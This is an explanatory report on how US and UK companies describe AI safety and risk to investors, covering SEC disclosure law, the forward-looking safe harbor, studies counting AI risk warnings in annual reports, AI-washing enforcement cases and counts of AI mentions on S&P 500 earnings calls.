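# How earnings calls, company filings and the business press present AI safety and risk to investors

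## What companies tell investors, and how the law shapes it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or a system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Companies that build or use AI describe these dangers to current and potential shareholders, mainly in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and on quarterly earnings calls. Bank analysts and financial journalists then relay those descriptions to a much larger audience.

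The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), an article in The Pomerantz Monitor, the newsletter of a law firm that represents shareholders. What a company tells investors about AI therefore depends on general securities law, much of it dating from 1933 and 1934, and on how the company's lawyers expect a court to apply it.

### The five channels

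US listed companies file an annual report on Form 10-K. Management writes it with lawyers and accountants, and anyone can read it free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Warnings about AI appear mostly in the risk factors, the section on what could hurt the company or its shares. *How to Read a 10-K*, a guide for private investors on the SEC's website, notes that companies generally list risk factors in order of importance. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, supported the 2005 rule that brought them into annual reports, and at the time he expected two or three pages on what worried management most. They have become one of the longest sections. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he called them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". The SEC tried to shorten them in 2020 by requiring a summary from any company whose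 risk factors ran past fifteen pages, but many companies kept the long text and put the summary on top.

Investors who lose money on a false annual report can sue for fraud under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The SEC can bring its own case. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report, and certifying one they know to be false is a crime. According to the SEC's guide to the annual report form, its staff must review every listed company's financial statements at least once every three years, but this requirement doesn't cover the warnings about AI.

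A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), files a prospectus on Form S-1. The company writes it with its lawyers and with the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. Prospective buyers and reporters read it, often because it is the first detailed account a private company has given of itself. Errors in a prospectus carry more legal risk than errors in most other filings, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company strictly liable for a material misstatement. Buyers need not prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense. Sidley Austin's *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC from a law firm that advises companies on going public, attributes the length of risk factors to fear of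 lawsuits. It says lawyers keep even generic risks in case a plaintiff later claims that leaving one out was an omission.

Shareholders may find it harder to use these rights in future. Until September 2025, SEC staff informally blocked initial public offerings by companies whose governing documents forced shareholder disputes into private arbitration. Atkins said the SEC has dropped that practice, but Delaware, the leading state for incorporation, prohibits such clauses for federal securities claims.

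An earnings call is a quarterly conference call on which executives present results and take questions from analysts. Staff usually script the opening remarks, and lawyers check the text. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on February 4, three executives of Google's parent company read statements before the question session. Fund managers and reporters listen to these calls, and anyone can join the webcast. No rule requires a company to hold a call or to discuss safety on it. The law does require a written quarterly report, though in May the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead. Fraud law covers both spoken and written statements, so an executive who lies on a call exposes the company to liability much as a false annual report would.

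Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish share forecasts and ratings for clients, mostly investment funds. They must certify that each research note reflects their own views, and they can face a fraud case if they knowingly publish a false one. An honest forecast that turns out wrong does little harm to an analyst beyond their reputation. The analyst's bank may be selling the company's shares when the note is published. SEC Rule 139 lets the bank keep publishing research on certain companies without the research counting as an offer of shares, and Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to extend that exemption to more companies.

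Business journalists owe shareholders no duty of disclosure. A company harmed by a false story can sue for defamation, but in US courts a prominent company usually has to prove that the outlet knew the story was false or ignored serious doubts about it. Much of what reporters know comes from company filings. A guide for reporters, also titled *How to read a 10-K*, suggests working out whether a risk applies to the whole industry or only to the company. This is useful with AI warnings, since many of them would fit any firm in the sector. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects to a September 2026 SEC proposal to drop the separate annual report that companies send to shareholders, partly because that report is usually easier to read than the 10-K.

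### What counts as material

Most of these liabilities apply only to material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding what to do. The Supreme Court set this standard in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976). In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins cites the same decision's warning against burying shareholders in trivia.

AI dangers are mostly events that may never happen. For such events, the Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that materiality depends on the probability of the event and its size, in light of the company's whole activity. A 1% chance that an AI system causes a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $100 million. That is about 0.3% of the $34.5 billion net income Alphabet reported for the last quarter of 2025, but half a year's sales for a start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue. Courts weigh the two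 factors without literally multiplying them, but the calculation shows why the same danger can be material at one company and negligible at another. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that would bankrupt the company ten times over matters no more to them, as shareholders, than one that would bankrupt it once.

### The safe harbor, and why a first share sale falls outside it

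Executives would say little about the future if every missed forecast led to a lawsuit, so in 1995 Congress gave them a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which investors cannot win damages over a forecast. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a forward-looking statement is one about the future, such as a revenue projection or management's plans for a product. A company is not liable in a private lawsuit if it labeled the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" naming the important factors that could make results differ. It is also not liable if the statement was immaterial, or if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

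The law allows a short announcement for spoken forecasts, because the full cautions are too long to read out on a call. The speaker must say that the statement is forward-looking and that actual results could differ materially, and must direct listeners to a readily available document containing the full cautions. In February, Jim Friedland, Alphabet's head of investor relations, did this in under a minute. He told listeners that some statements "may be considered forward-looking" and that "actual results could differ materially", and referred them to the company's annual and quarterly reports, "including the risk factors".

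The risk factors in the filing thus protect the forecasts on the call. This gives a company reason to list many risks even when its executives expect few of them to occur, and someone who hears only the call gets the optimism without the cautions that protect it legally. The cautions must be specific because courts do not accept boilerplate, as The Pomerantz Monitor warns. Wording that stays the same from year to year may also suggest that the company is warning of something that has already happened.

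The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. It also covers only statements about the future. "We expect to release the model in May" qualifies, but a safety claim such as "we tested the model for six weeks" is about the past and is not protected if it is false.

The safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. The statute protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it also excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". Sidley Austin writes that the safe harbor "arguably" does not apply to IPOs, which is too cautious, because the exclusion is explicit unless the SEC provides otherwise by rule. The usual argument for the exclusion is that people buying shares in a newly listed company have no record of past forecasts to compare with the new ones. Once the company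 is listed, a parallel provision of the same title, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, extends the protection to its annual reports and calls.

The exclusion, combined with strict liability, keeps projections out of prospectuses. Amanda Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, observes that companies going public do not share them. Sidley's lawyers report that companies and underwriters generally remove them from investor presentations as well. Companies can still use an older defense that judges developed, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which enough specific warning can make a forecast not misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that this defense is available to both public and private companies. A developer going public therefore has a strong incentive to warn that safety testing could delay its next model,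 but little incentive to estimate how long the delay would last or what it would cost.

### Three frames and a test

Companies present safety to investors in three main ways. In the cost frame, safety means spending, delay or lost sales. In the liability frame, safety failures can lead to lawsuits, fines, lost reputation or uninsured losses. In the advantage frame, safety is a reason customers choose the company, or is itself a product the company sells. Investors call such an advantage a moat if it lasts.

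They differ in whether money leaves or enters the company, and in whether it moves because the company took precautions or because its precautions failed. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and holds it until May for more safety testing. The statements in this table are invented.

| Frame | Money | Cause | The held-back model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Out | Care | "Further testing moved the release to May and will lower second-quarter revenue by about $200 million." |
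| Liability | Out | Failure of care | "If we release a model before finding its dangerous uses, we could face lawsuits and fines." |
| Advantage | In | Care | "Banks and hospitals buy from us because we hold a model back until it is ready." |

The cost, liability and advantage statements could all be true, and one company could make all three in the same month. It could use the cost statement to explain a weak forecast on its earnings call, the liability statement in its annual report, and the advantage statement wherever it is selling. No lawyer would let a client make a fourth statement in writing, that it earned money because it took less care. The idea appears indirectly, in warnings that less careful rivals may win customers. Those warnings belong to the cost frame, because the company would be losing sales through its own caution.

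Real passages are harder to classify. In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft warns that people could use its AI systems in ways that are "unintended or inappropriate" and that this could damage its reputation, which is plainly the liability frame. Disney warns in its annual report that generative AI could produce cheap content to compete with its own. That is an AI risk but not a safety one, so the test rightly leaves it unclassified. On Alphabet's February call, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, listed "security" among the qualities that make its AI products superior, a clear case of the advantage frame. He also described Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, as well placed to keep growing "with safety at the core". That leans towards the same frame, though he did not connect safety to any customer or sale.

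Some commentators present disclosure itself as an advantage. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* argues that companies that clearly explain their AI governance in annual reports position themselves for a "favorable cost of capital", meaning cheaper funding from investors, but it does not measure the effect.

### Harm to others, and silence

Every statement in the table is about the developer's money, and none mentions who might have been hurt if the model had been released in March. US law has no general requirement to mention those people, even in a passage that uses the liability frame, because materiality depends on what matters to an investor. Atkins wants to tie disclosure rules even more closely to "financial materiality". The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use double materiality, which counts harm a company does to others as well as harm to the company. If a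 chatbot's bad medical advice injures a patient, the injury itself counts under the European standard once it is serious enough, whereas under the American standard it counts when it threatens the company with a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers.

Silence is harder to assess because US law permits much of it. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b). They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that is misleading because of what the company left out. The law is stricter for prospectuses, since Section 11 also covers the omission of a material fact that the rules require. The safe harbor does not require companies to update their forecasts.

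Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026), from a law firm that advises companies, recommends introducing risk factors with a statement that they are management's opinions about possible future risks and contain no factual assertions about past events. That may be sound legal advice, but it means a reader cannot infer from "our AI systems could cause harm" that the systems have not already caused harm.

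Reform could widen the gap. Atkins has suggested protecting companies that leave out the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most businesses. It is unclear whether AI would qualify, but it is an obvious candidate because nearly every large company lists it as a risk. If it did qualify, the number of companies that mention AI risk would fall without any change in the risk. Readers can therefore infer little from a company's silence unless there is evidence that it had something to report, such as a warning in its annual report on a subject its executives never raise on calls.

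### Measuring the market's reaction

Researchers who want to know whether investors responded to a statement look at the share price, after removing the part of the movement that the whole market explains. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *b* measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate both from trading data before the event, often covering several months. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2 and the market falls 2% on the day of an announcement, the expected return is −2.4%. A share that fell 3% has an abnormal return of −0.6%. If the share's abnormal return swings by 1.5% in either direction on an ordinary day, a drop of 0.6% cannot be distinguished from normal variation.

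The method works badly in two situations common with AI news. A newly listed company has no trading history from which to estimate *a* and *b*, so researchers have to use values from similar companies. A warning about AI as a whole can also move the large technology companies that make up much of the market index. The formula then subtracts part of the reaction it is supposed to measure, and the abnormal return comes out too small.

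## AI risk in annual reports

In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest US listed companies, warned investors about AI in an annual report. By the end of 2025, 83% did. These figures come from The Conference Board, a business membership organization with a research arm. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) gives 58% for 2024, and The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* gives 72% for reports available by August 15, 2025.

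At least part of the rise from 72% to 83% in four months probably comes from companies that file later in the year, since each company files only one annual report a year. Disney and Visa, for example, end their financial years in late September, so they had not filed their 2025 reports by August. The Board also defines AI broadly enough to include robotics and automation, so the share of companies that warned about chatbots and other generative AI is probably lower.

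### Counting the American warnings

Reputational risk was the most common type of warning in the Board's August count, at 38% of companies. Forty-five companies warned that an AI project might not deliver what they had promised, 42 that an AI tool might go wrong in front of customers, and 24 that they might mishandle private data. Cybersecurity came next at 20%, the same share as in 2024. The largest group there, 40 companies, said AI makes attackers faster and more skillful. Forty-one companies warned that AI rules are changing and differ from place to place. Only six raised unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. The number of companies giving warnings grew fastest in finance, from 14 in 2023 to 63 in 2025, and in health care, from 5 to 47.

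Nearly all of these disclosures use the liability frame. In a warning about reputation, a chatbot's dangerous advice to a customer matters because it could bring the company bad publicity. The Pomerantz Monitor notes that even in such warnings, only a handful of companies dealt specifically with false or unreliable AI output.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a Maastricht University study, includes smaller listed companies that the S&P 500 leaves out. It covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for 2020 to 2024. The researchers used software to find terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deepfake", then checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

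In the part of the annual report where a company describes its business, mentions of AI rose more slowly, from 12% to almost 25%. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some of the 26% may fear hackers or rivals who use AI, and others may have copied a paragraph that was common in other companies' reports.

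The Maastricht researchers then read the warnings of 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI risk for the first time in 2024 without mentioning AI in their business description. On average, the technology firms devoted 17 sentences to legal risk, 11 to competition and two to reputation. They devoted eight to what the researchers call societal risks, such as misuse, discrimination and system failures.

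None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses, environmental damage or dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could help cause mass harm, for instance by making weapons easier to develop. The sample is small and its filings date from early 2025 or before, but it includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all of which build advanced AI models.

The large technology firms also tended to blame others for the dangers they did mention. Meta warned that it may not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. Cognizant, an IT services company, was more open about its own part, writing that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. This is a rare example of an annual report presenting AI safety as a cost.

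Using language models, Sean Greaves of the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, found that 380 companies in the S&P 500 had added or expanded a warning about AI since the previous year (*Their capital at risk*, 2025). The new text dealt with malicious people using AI in 193 cases, competition in 168, and the possibility that AI would not deliver the expected benefits in 57. The number of companies mentioning biased AI rose from 70 to 146. Greaves also found that companies seldom warned about job losses, even though they are a prominent public concern.

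### The British study

None of these counts measures how much a reader learns from a warning. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to measure this for the United Kingdom in *The AI Risk Observatory*. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they collected 9,821 annual reports published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 listed companies. That is 93% of the UK-incorporated companies on the London and Aquis stock exchanges, although small companies have fewer reports in the collection. British law requires a company to describe its principal risks, and under official guidance the risks it describes should be specific to the company.

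Software first searches each annual report for a fixed list of terms, from "machine learning" to "ChatGPT". A word like "automation" is not enough on its own. The software saves each match with the two paragraphs on either side, which produced 24,189 passages. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then reads each passage and can label it as describing the company's use of AI, an AI supplier, a risk, or a harm, which means a specific incident that AI has already caused. The risk label applies only if the passage presents AI as the source of the danger. A paragraph that mentions AI in one sentence and an unrelated danger in the next should not receive it.

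The model then grades the substance of each risk passage. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate, because any company could print it. A warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations is moderate, because it names an area of risk but doesn't explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing to prevent it. A passage is substantive if it reports, for example, that the company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date. Each report receives the most common grade among its risk passages, or the higher grade if there is a tie.

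The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023, then tripled to 30.4% in 2024 and reached 41.2% in 2025. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 11% were classified as boilerplate, 78.5% as moderate and 10.4% as substantive. The 67 substantive reports made up 4.3% of all reports that year.

Jaworski and Sutton describe 4.3% as the share of reports that contain substantive disclosure of AI risk, but the share with at least one substantive passage is probably higher. Under their rule, a report with two substantive passages and three moderate ones is graded "moderate" and isn't counted. Their comparison with other subjects is more reliable, because the same rule applies to all of them. Among reports that describe the company's own use of AI, 33.8% are substantive about it, more than three times the corresponding share for risk.

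Large companies mention AI risk in their annual reports far more often than small ones. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London exchange, mentioned it, close to the Conference Board's figure for large US companies that August. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, the share was 6.4%. Use of AI explains only part of the variation. More than half of the 20 reports from data infrastructure companies described using AI, but only two mentioned it as a risk.

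Seven of the 9,821 reports received the harm label. Jaworski and Sutton read all nine labelled passages and judged that five, in four reports, described real incidents. They attribute the low number to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, which is surely most of the explanation. Regulators and courts hear about accidents too small to interest shareholders. Boards also have little reason to disclose an embarrassing accident voluntarily.

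The exact number is less reliable. To test the method, one person labeled 474 passages from 30 reports by hand, and the researchers then reviewed every case where the model disagreed. The model attached the harm label to 40 of these passages and was wrong each time, which is hard to reconcile with only nine harm labels in the whole collection. It did much better with the risk label, finding 97% of the passages that should have had it, and 82% of the passages it marked were correct. It was poor at sorting risks into ten types, so the finding that competition (27.4% of reports) narrowly leads cybersecurity (25.7%) is shaky.

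### How the rules of counting change the answer

The four main counts differ in whom they cover and in what they treat as a warning.

| Source | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | At least one AI risk, with AI broadly defined | 83% by December 2025 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 7,000 US-listed companies | An AI term in the risk factors | 43% for 2024 |
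| Greaves | S&P 500 | A new or longer AI warning than the year before | 380 companies in 2025 |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK-incorporated listed companies | A passage that presents AI as the source of a danger | 41.2% of reports in 2025 |

The counts differ even where they cover the same companies. Greaves found new or longer warnings about malicious use of AI at 193 companies, or 39% of the index. The Conference Board found AI-related cybersecurity risk of any kind, old or new, at only 20%. Greaves counted 67 companies that named the EU AI Act, while the Board listed 41 under changing regulation in general. One possible explanation is that the Board records only the themes a company stresses. Reputation ranks first among risks in the Board's count and last in the Maastricht count of sentences, perhaps because a sentence about a chatbot that insults customers could be classified under reputation,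 law or technical failure.

Greaves's counts changed between the April and July versions of the study. *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025), the April version, reported that 178 companies had added or expanded warnings about malicious use, and the July version reported 193. Later filings could explain that increase, but they cannot easily explain why the number of companies that mentioned bias in the previous year's reports fell from 76 to 70. Those reports were already fixed, so the method or the list of companies must have changed.

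*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, measured how large such effects can get. Gun ran 15,600 US annual reports through four language model setups, stored the answers, and then changed only the rules for counting them. The study covers economic shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, not AI risk. The procedure is similar, though, because a model labels what it finds in a filing and the researcher decides which labels count.

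For a setup built on Google's Gemma model, Gun varied which sections of the report to read, and whether to count a vague "other" category along with named events. These are the shares of 8,987 reports that the setup flagged as mentioning a current or past shock:

| Sections read | Named events only | Named events and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 33.7% | 69.0% |
| Risk factors, business description and management's discussion of results | 45.6% | 89.4% |

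The model read each report once, so the whole difference between 34% and 89% comes from decisions made afterwards. Gun picked the setup with the widest gap for this comparison. The choice of model also matters, since the four setups flagged between 27% and 50% of the same reports under the narrowest rules.

Gun also examined the original procedure's quality check, which threw out everything the model had found in a report's risk factors if one quotation did not match the text. For Skyworks Solutions, a chip company, four of 32 quotations failed, so the procedure also discarded a valid finding about an economic shock. Judging each part of the answer separately raised the share of risk factor sections usable in all four setups from 78% to 99%. Most of the lost sections were long, and many were old, so a strict rule can make a subject seem to spread over time when only the software's success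 rate has improved.

The choice of rules can even reverse a conclusion. The companies that the Gemma setup flagged looked less likely than others to be in financial distress under the narrowest rules, but more likely under the widest.

The British figures also depend on how passages are counted. If Jaworski and Sutton count only passages that explicitly state that AI causes the danger, the 41.2% for 2025 falls to 30.3%. Counting only passages graded as substantive lowers it to 4.3%. The share rises over time under every version, so a reader can rely on the finding that warnings about AI multiplied between 2022 and 2025, but should not compare one organization's percentage with another's.

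### Lawyers' text or real concern

Much of the text is defensive. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025) of Jones Walker, a law firm that advises companies, call the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and say that lawyers often look at what similar companies have written. On this view, the growth from 12% to 83% mostly reflects law firms reusing each other's wording.

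Mentions of AI risk in the British annual reports studied tripled between 2023 and 2024, while the share of reports describing actual use of AI rose only from 25.8% to 36.8%. The danger at these companies is unlikely to have tripled in a year. Some of the warnings are also vague. Visa warned that its use of AI is "subject to various risks at each stage of use", which is true of nearly everything a company does. The Conference Board found 11 companies that warned AI could harm their reputation without saying how.

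Executives also give a different account in private. In a survey of 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, the Board found that 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company. In the August count of annual reports, cybersecurity was far behind reputation. If the reports faithfully recorded what managers worry about, the two rankings would probably match more closely, although the survey and the count categorize risks differently.

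There is also evidence that warnings about AI risk have become more common without becoming less substantive. Jaworski and Sutton grade only about one in nine British reports that mention AI risk as boilerplate. Reports that discuss the risk substantively grew from 0.3% to 4.3% of all reports, about the same proportional growth as in all mentions, though from a base of very few reports. Since 2023, roughly a tenth of the reports with a warning have been substantive.

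The risks companies describe also vary with their circumstances, which suggests that they are not only copying each other. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports that companies in the S&P Europe 350 most often present AI as making cyberattacks worse. US companies, by contrast, most often present it as a threat to reputation. European companies also write more about documentation and controls, which the EU AI Act requires of them. Tempus AI, a US health care company that sells AI products, listed inaccuracy, bias and toxicity in its systems' output among its risks.

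Lee and his colleagues take the middle position that the warnings show which themes a company thought important enough to include, but not which it fears most. This seems right but incomplete. The Conference Board also found that only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors claim AI expertise, so a board can approve a paragraph about AI without knowing much about it. Copying explains why almost every company now has such a paragraph, but not why a sentence appears in only one company's report, and that sentence is more useful to an investor than the overall count.

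Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Hedged language may be customary in annual reports, and companies may not yet manage AI well enough to describe how they do it. They may also want to show regulators that they are aware of the subject, or fear that detail will bring lawsuits and frighten investors. Time will help companies that are still learning to manage AI, but only a rule would make a deliberately vague company more specific. The UK has something close to such a rule. For financial years that began in January 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. AIM companies are exempt.

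### Cases about AI washing

US companies can get into legal trouble for promising too much about AI or for warning too little about its risks. Under Gary Gensler, its chair until January 2025, the SEC repeatedly warned against "AI washing", or making false or inflated claims to investors about a company's use of AI.

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their personal data, including social media and spending records, in a machine learning system that chose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, a claim it could not back up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

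Presto Automation, which settled with the SEC in January 2025, was a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. It said the system removed the need for human order takers, but human workers had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because of the company's poor finances.

In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought criminal charges against him. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were filling in the forms by hand.

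Only one of the four companies, Presto, was filing annual reports. All four cases concern companies that made their AI sound better than it was, and none concerns a hidden danger. The cases therefore give companies a strong reason to warn that their AI may disappoint, but little reason to describe how it might hurt someone. This fits the Conference Board's count, in which failed AI projects were the most common reputational worry. Lee and his colleagues think the AI washing cases probably influenced what companies chose to mention.

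The SEC remains interested in AI disclosures under its present leadership. Its head of enforcement has said that staff lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

Shareholders have also sued companies over AI. In 2022 investors sued Upstart, an online lender, claiming that it had exaggerated how well its AI model could judge borrowers as the economy changed, and in 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of the case proceed. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued over the company's statements about when an improved version of its Siri assistant would be ready. The same month, Reddit shareholders sued, claiming that the company had played down how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI search summaries. The Reddit case concerns an undisclosed AI risk, but the risk is to Reddit's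 own business. In each suit the alleged victims are people who paid too much for shares.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A risk factor can mislead if the event it warns about has already happened. In 1996 a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead when you know the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

In 2018 Alphabet discovered that a fault in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data for about three years. In its next quarterly reports, the company told investors that its risk factors had not changed materially. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case go ahead. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

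The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that third parties might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it.

Courts elsewhere are more lenient. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit (Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee) held that risk factors describe what may happen and that investors do not read them as statements about the present.

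Suppose a bank knows that its chatbot gave thousands of customers wrong information in March, and its next annual report warns that errors by its AI systems "could" harm customers. Shareholders in California could argue that this warning is a half-truth if the incident was large enough to be material, but in Ohio they would probably lose. If the bank had left AI out of its risk factors altogether, the Supreme Court's Macquarie decision would protect it from a private fraud suit over pure silence in either state, but it would also lose the warning that protects its forecasts. The safest course is to keep the warning and update it.

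In the April version of his study, Greaves noticed that many companies, including Gen Digital, Intel, Salesforce and Visa, had stopped writing that attackers might use AI and now wrote that attackers do. EBay disclosed that hackers had tried and failed to trick the company by imitating the voice of one of its leaders. Such attacks are easier to admit because the company is the target and outsiders are to blame. To write in the same way about its own AI system, a company would have to admit that it had hurt someone, and the British study found very few that had.

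### SEC policy in 2026

The SEC shows no sign of proposing a rule on AI disclosure. In June 2025 it withdrew a batch of proposals from Gary Gensler's time as chair, including one that would have restricted how brokers and investment advisers use AI and similar tools. That proposal would not have changed what listed companies put in their annual reports. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which cannot make rules, recommended that companies define "AI", describe how the board oversees it and report its effects where these are material. SEC chair Paul Atkins prefers to rely on the existing rules about material facts.

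The Maastricht researchers recommend specific rules on AI, like those the SEC adopted for cybersecurity in 2023. They cite earlier research finding that companies wrote more about climate and cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance. Scholars still dispute whether the longer cybersecurity passages were any better, so a rule on AI could produce more text without more information.

SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants shorter reports, and in January 2026 he opened a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. According to Atkins, public companies spend $2.7 billion a year on filing annual reports (Bloomberg Law, *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). One of his ideas is a general risk repository, a public document of standard warnings about industry-wide hazards that companies could refer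 to instead of repeating. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) says the repository's success would depend on whether investors could easily find it and still trusted the shorter filings. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) describes the changes as a threat to long-standing principles.

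The formal proposals so far deal with other subjects. According to CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026), the May proposals to allow six-monthly reports would also lighten the burden on smaller companies and take the SEC almost entirely out of disputes over shareholder proposals. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to what companies disclose about executive and director pay.

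A repository could improve what investors read about AI. In most of the British warnings, companies name a danger without explaining how it might harm them or what they are doing about it, and such text could move into a shared document with little loss. But someone would have to decide which warnings are general. "AI may produce inaccurate output" is generic in a restaurant chain's report, but it may be the most important sentence in the report of a company that sells AI medical advice.

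## AI on earnings calls across large US companies

Executives sound more positive about AI on earnings calls than their companies do in annual reports. They now mention it on most calls, which they did not do as recently as 2024.

### Counting the calls

Every quarter John Butters, an analyst at the financial data company FactSet, searches the transcripts of S&P 500 earnings calls for the term "AI". He found it on a little over 200 calls in each of the first three earnings seasons of 2024 and on 243 the next winter. Butters (2025), in *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited "AI"*, reported a fall to 210 in spring 2025, when new US tariffs were the big subject. S&P Global (2025), which tracks keywords on calls, found in May that AI was coming up less often in six of the eight sectors it examined, while mentions of tariffs rose.

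The drop did not last. Butters (2025), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, counted 287 such calls that summer, and the number has set a record every earnings season since.

| Results for | Calls held | Calls citing "AI", first count | Same season, as restated next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | March 15 to June 4, 2025 | 210 | 218 |
| Second quarter 2025 | June 15 to September 5, 2025 | 287 | 292 |
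| Third quarter 2025 | September 15 to December 4, 2025 | 306 | 314 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | December 15, 2025 to March 11, 2026 | 331 | 334 |
| First quarter 2026 | March 15 to June 11, 2026 | 337 | |

The restated numbers are slightly higher because FactSet applies the index's current membership to past seasons, and probably also because a few companies hold their calls after the cut-off date.

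Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, found the term on a record 337 of 498 calls, or 68%. The winter count was 331 of 485, also 68%, so the number rose only because FactSet had more calls to search. Technology companies cited AI on 97% of their calls, and financial companies on 92%. FactSet has not posted a newer count this autumn, though last year's autumn figure did not come out until December 8.

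Counting the calls that mention AI gives the same weight to a call in which the chief executive discusses AI for twenty minutes as to one in which somebody uses the word once. It misses companies that say only "machine learning" and does not separate promises from warnings. The count also does not rise when companies that already mention AI every quarter talk about it more. Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026), a post in a newsletter of market charts, put such mentions in August at about 2.7 times the previous year's level. This must refer to individual mentions rather than calls, because Butters counted 222 calls outside the technology sector in summer 2025, and 2.7 times 222 is about 600, more than the number of companies in the index.

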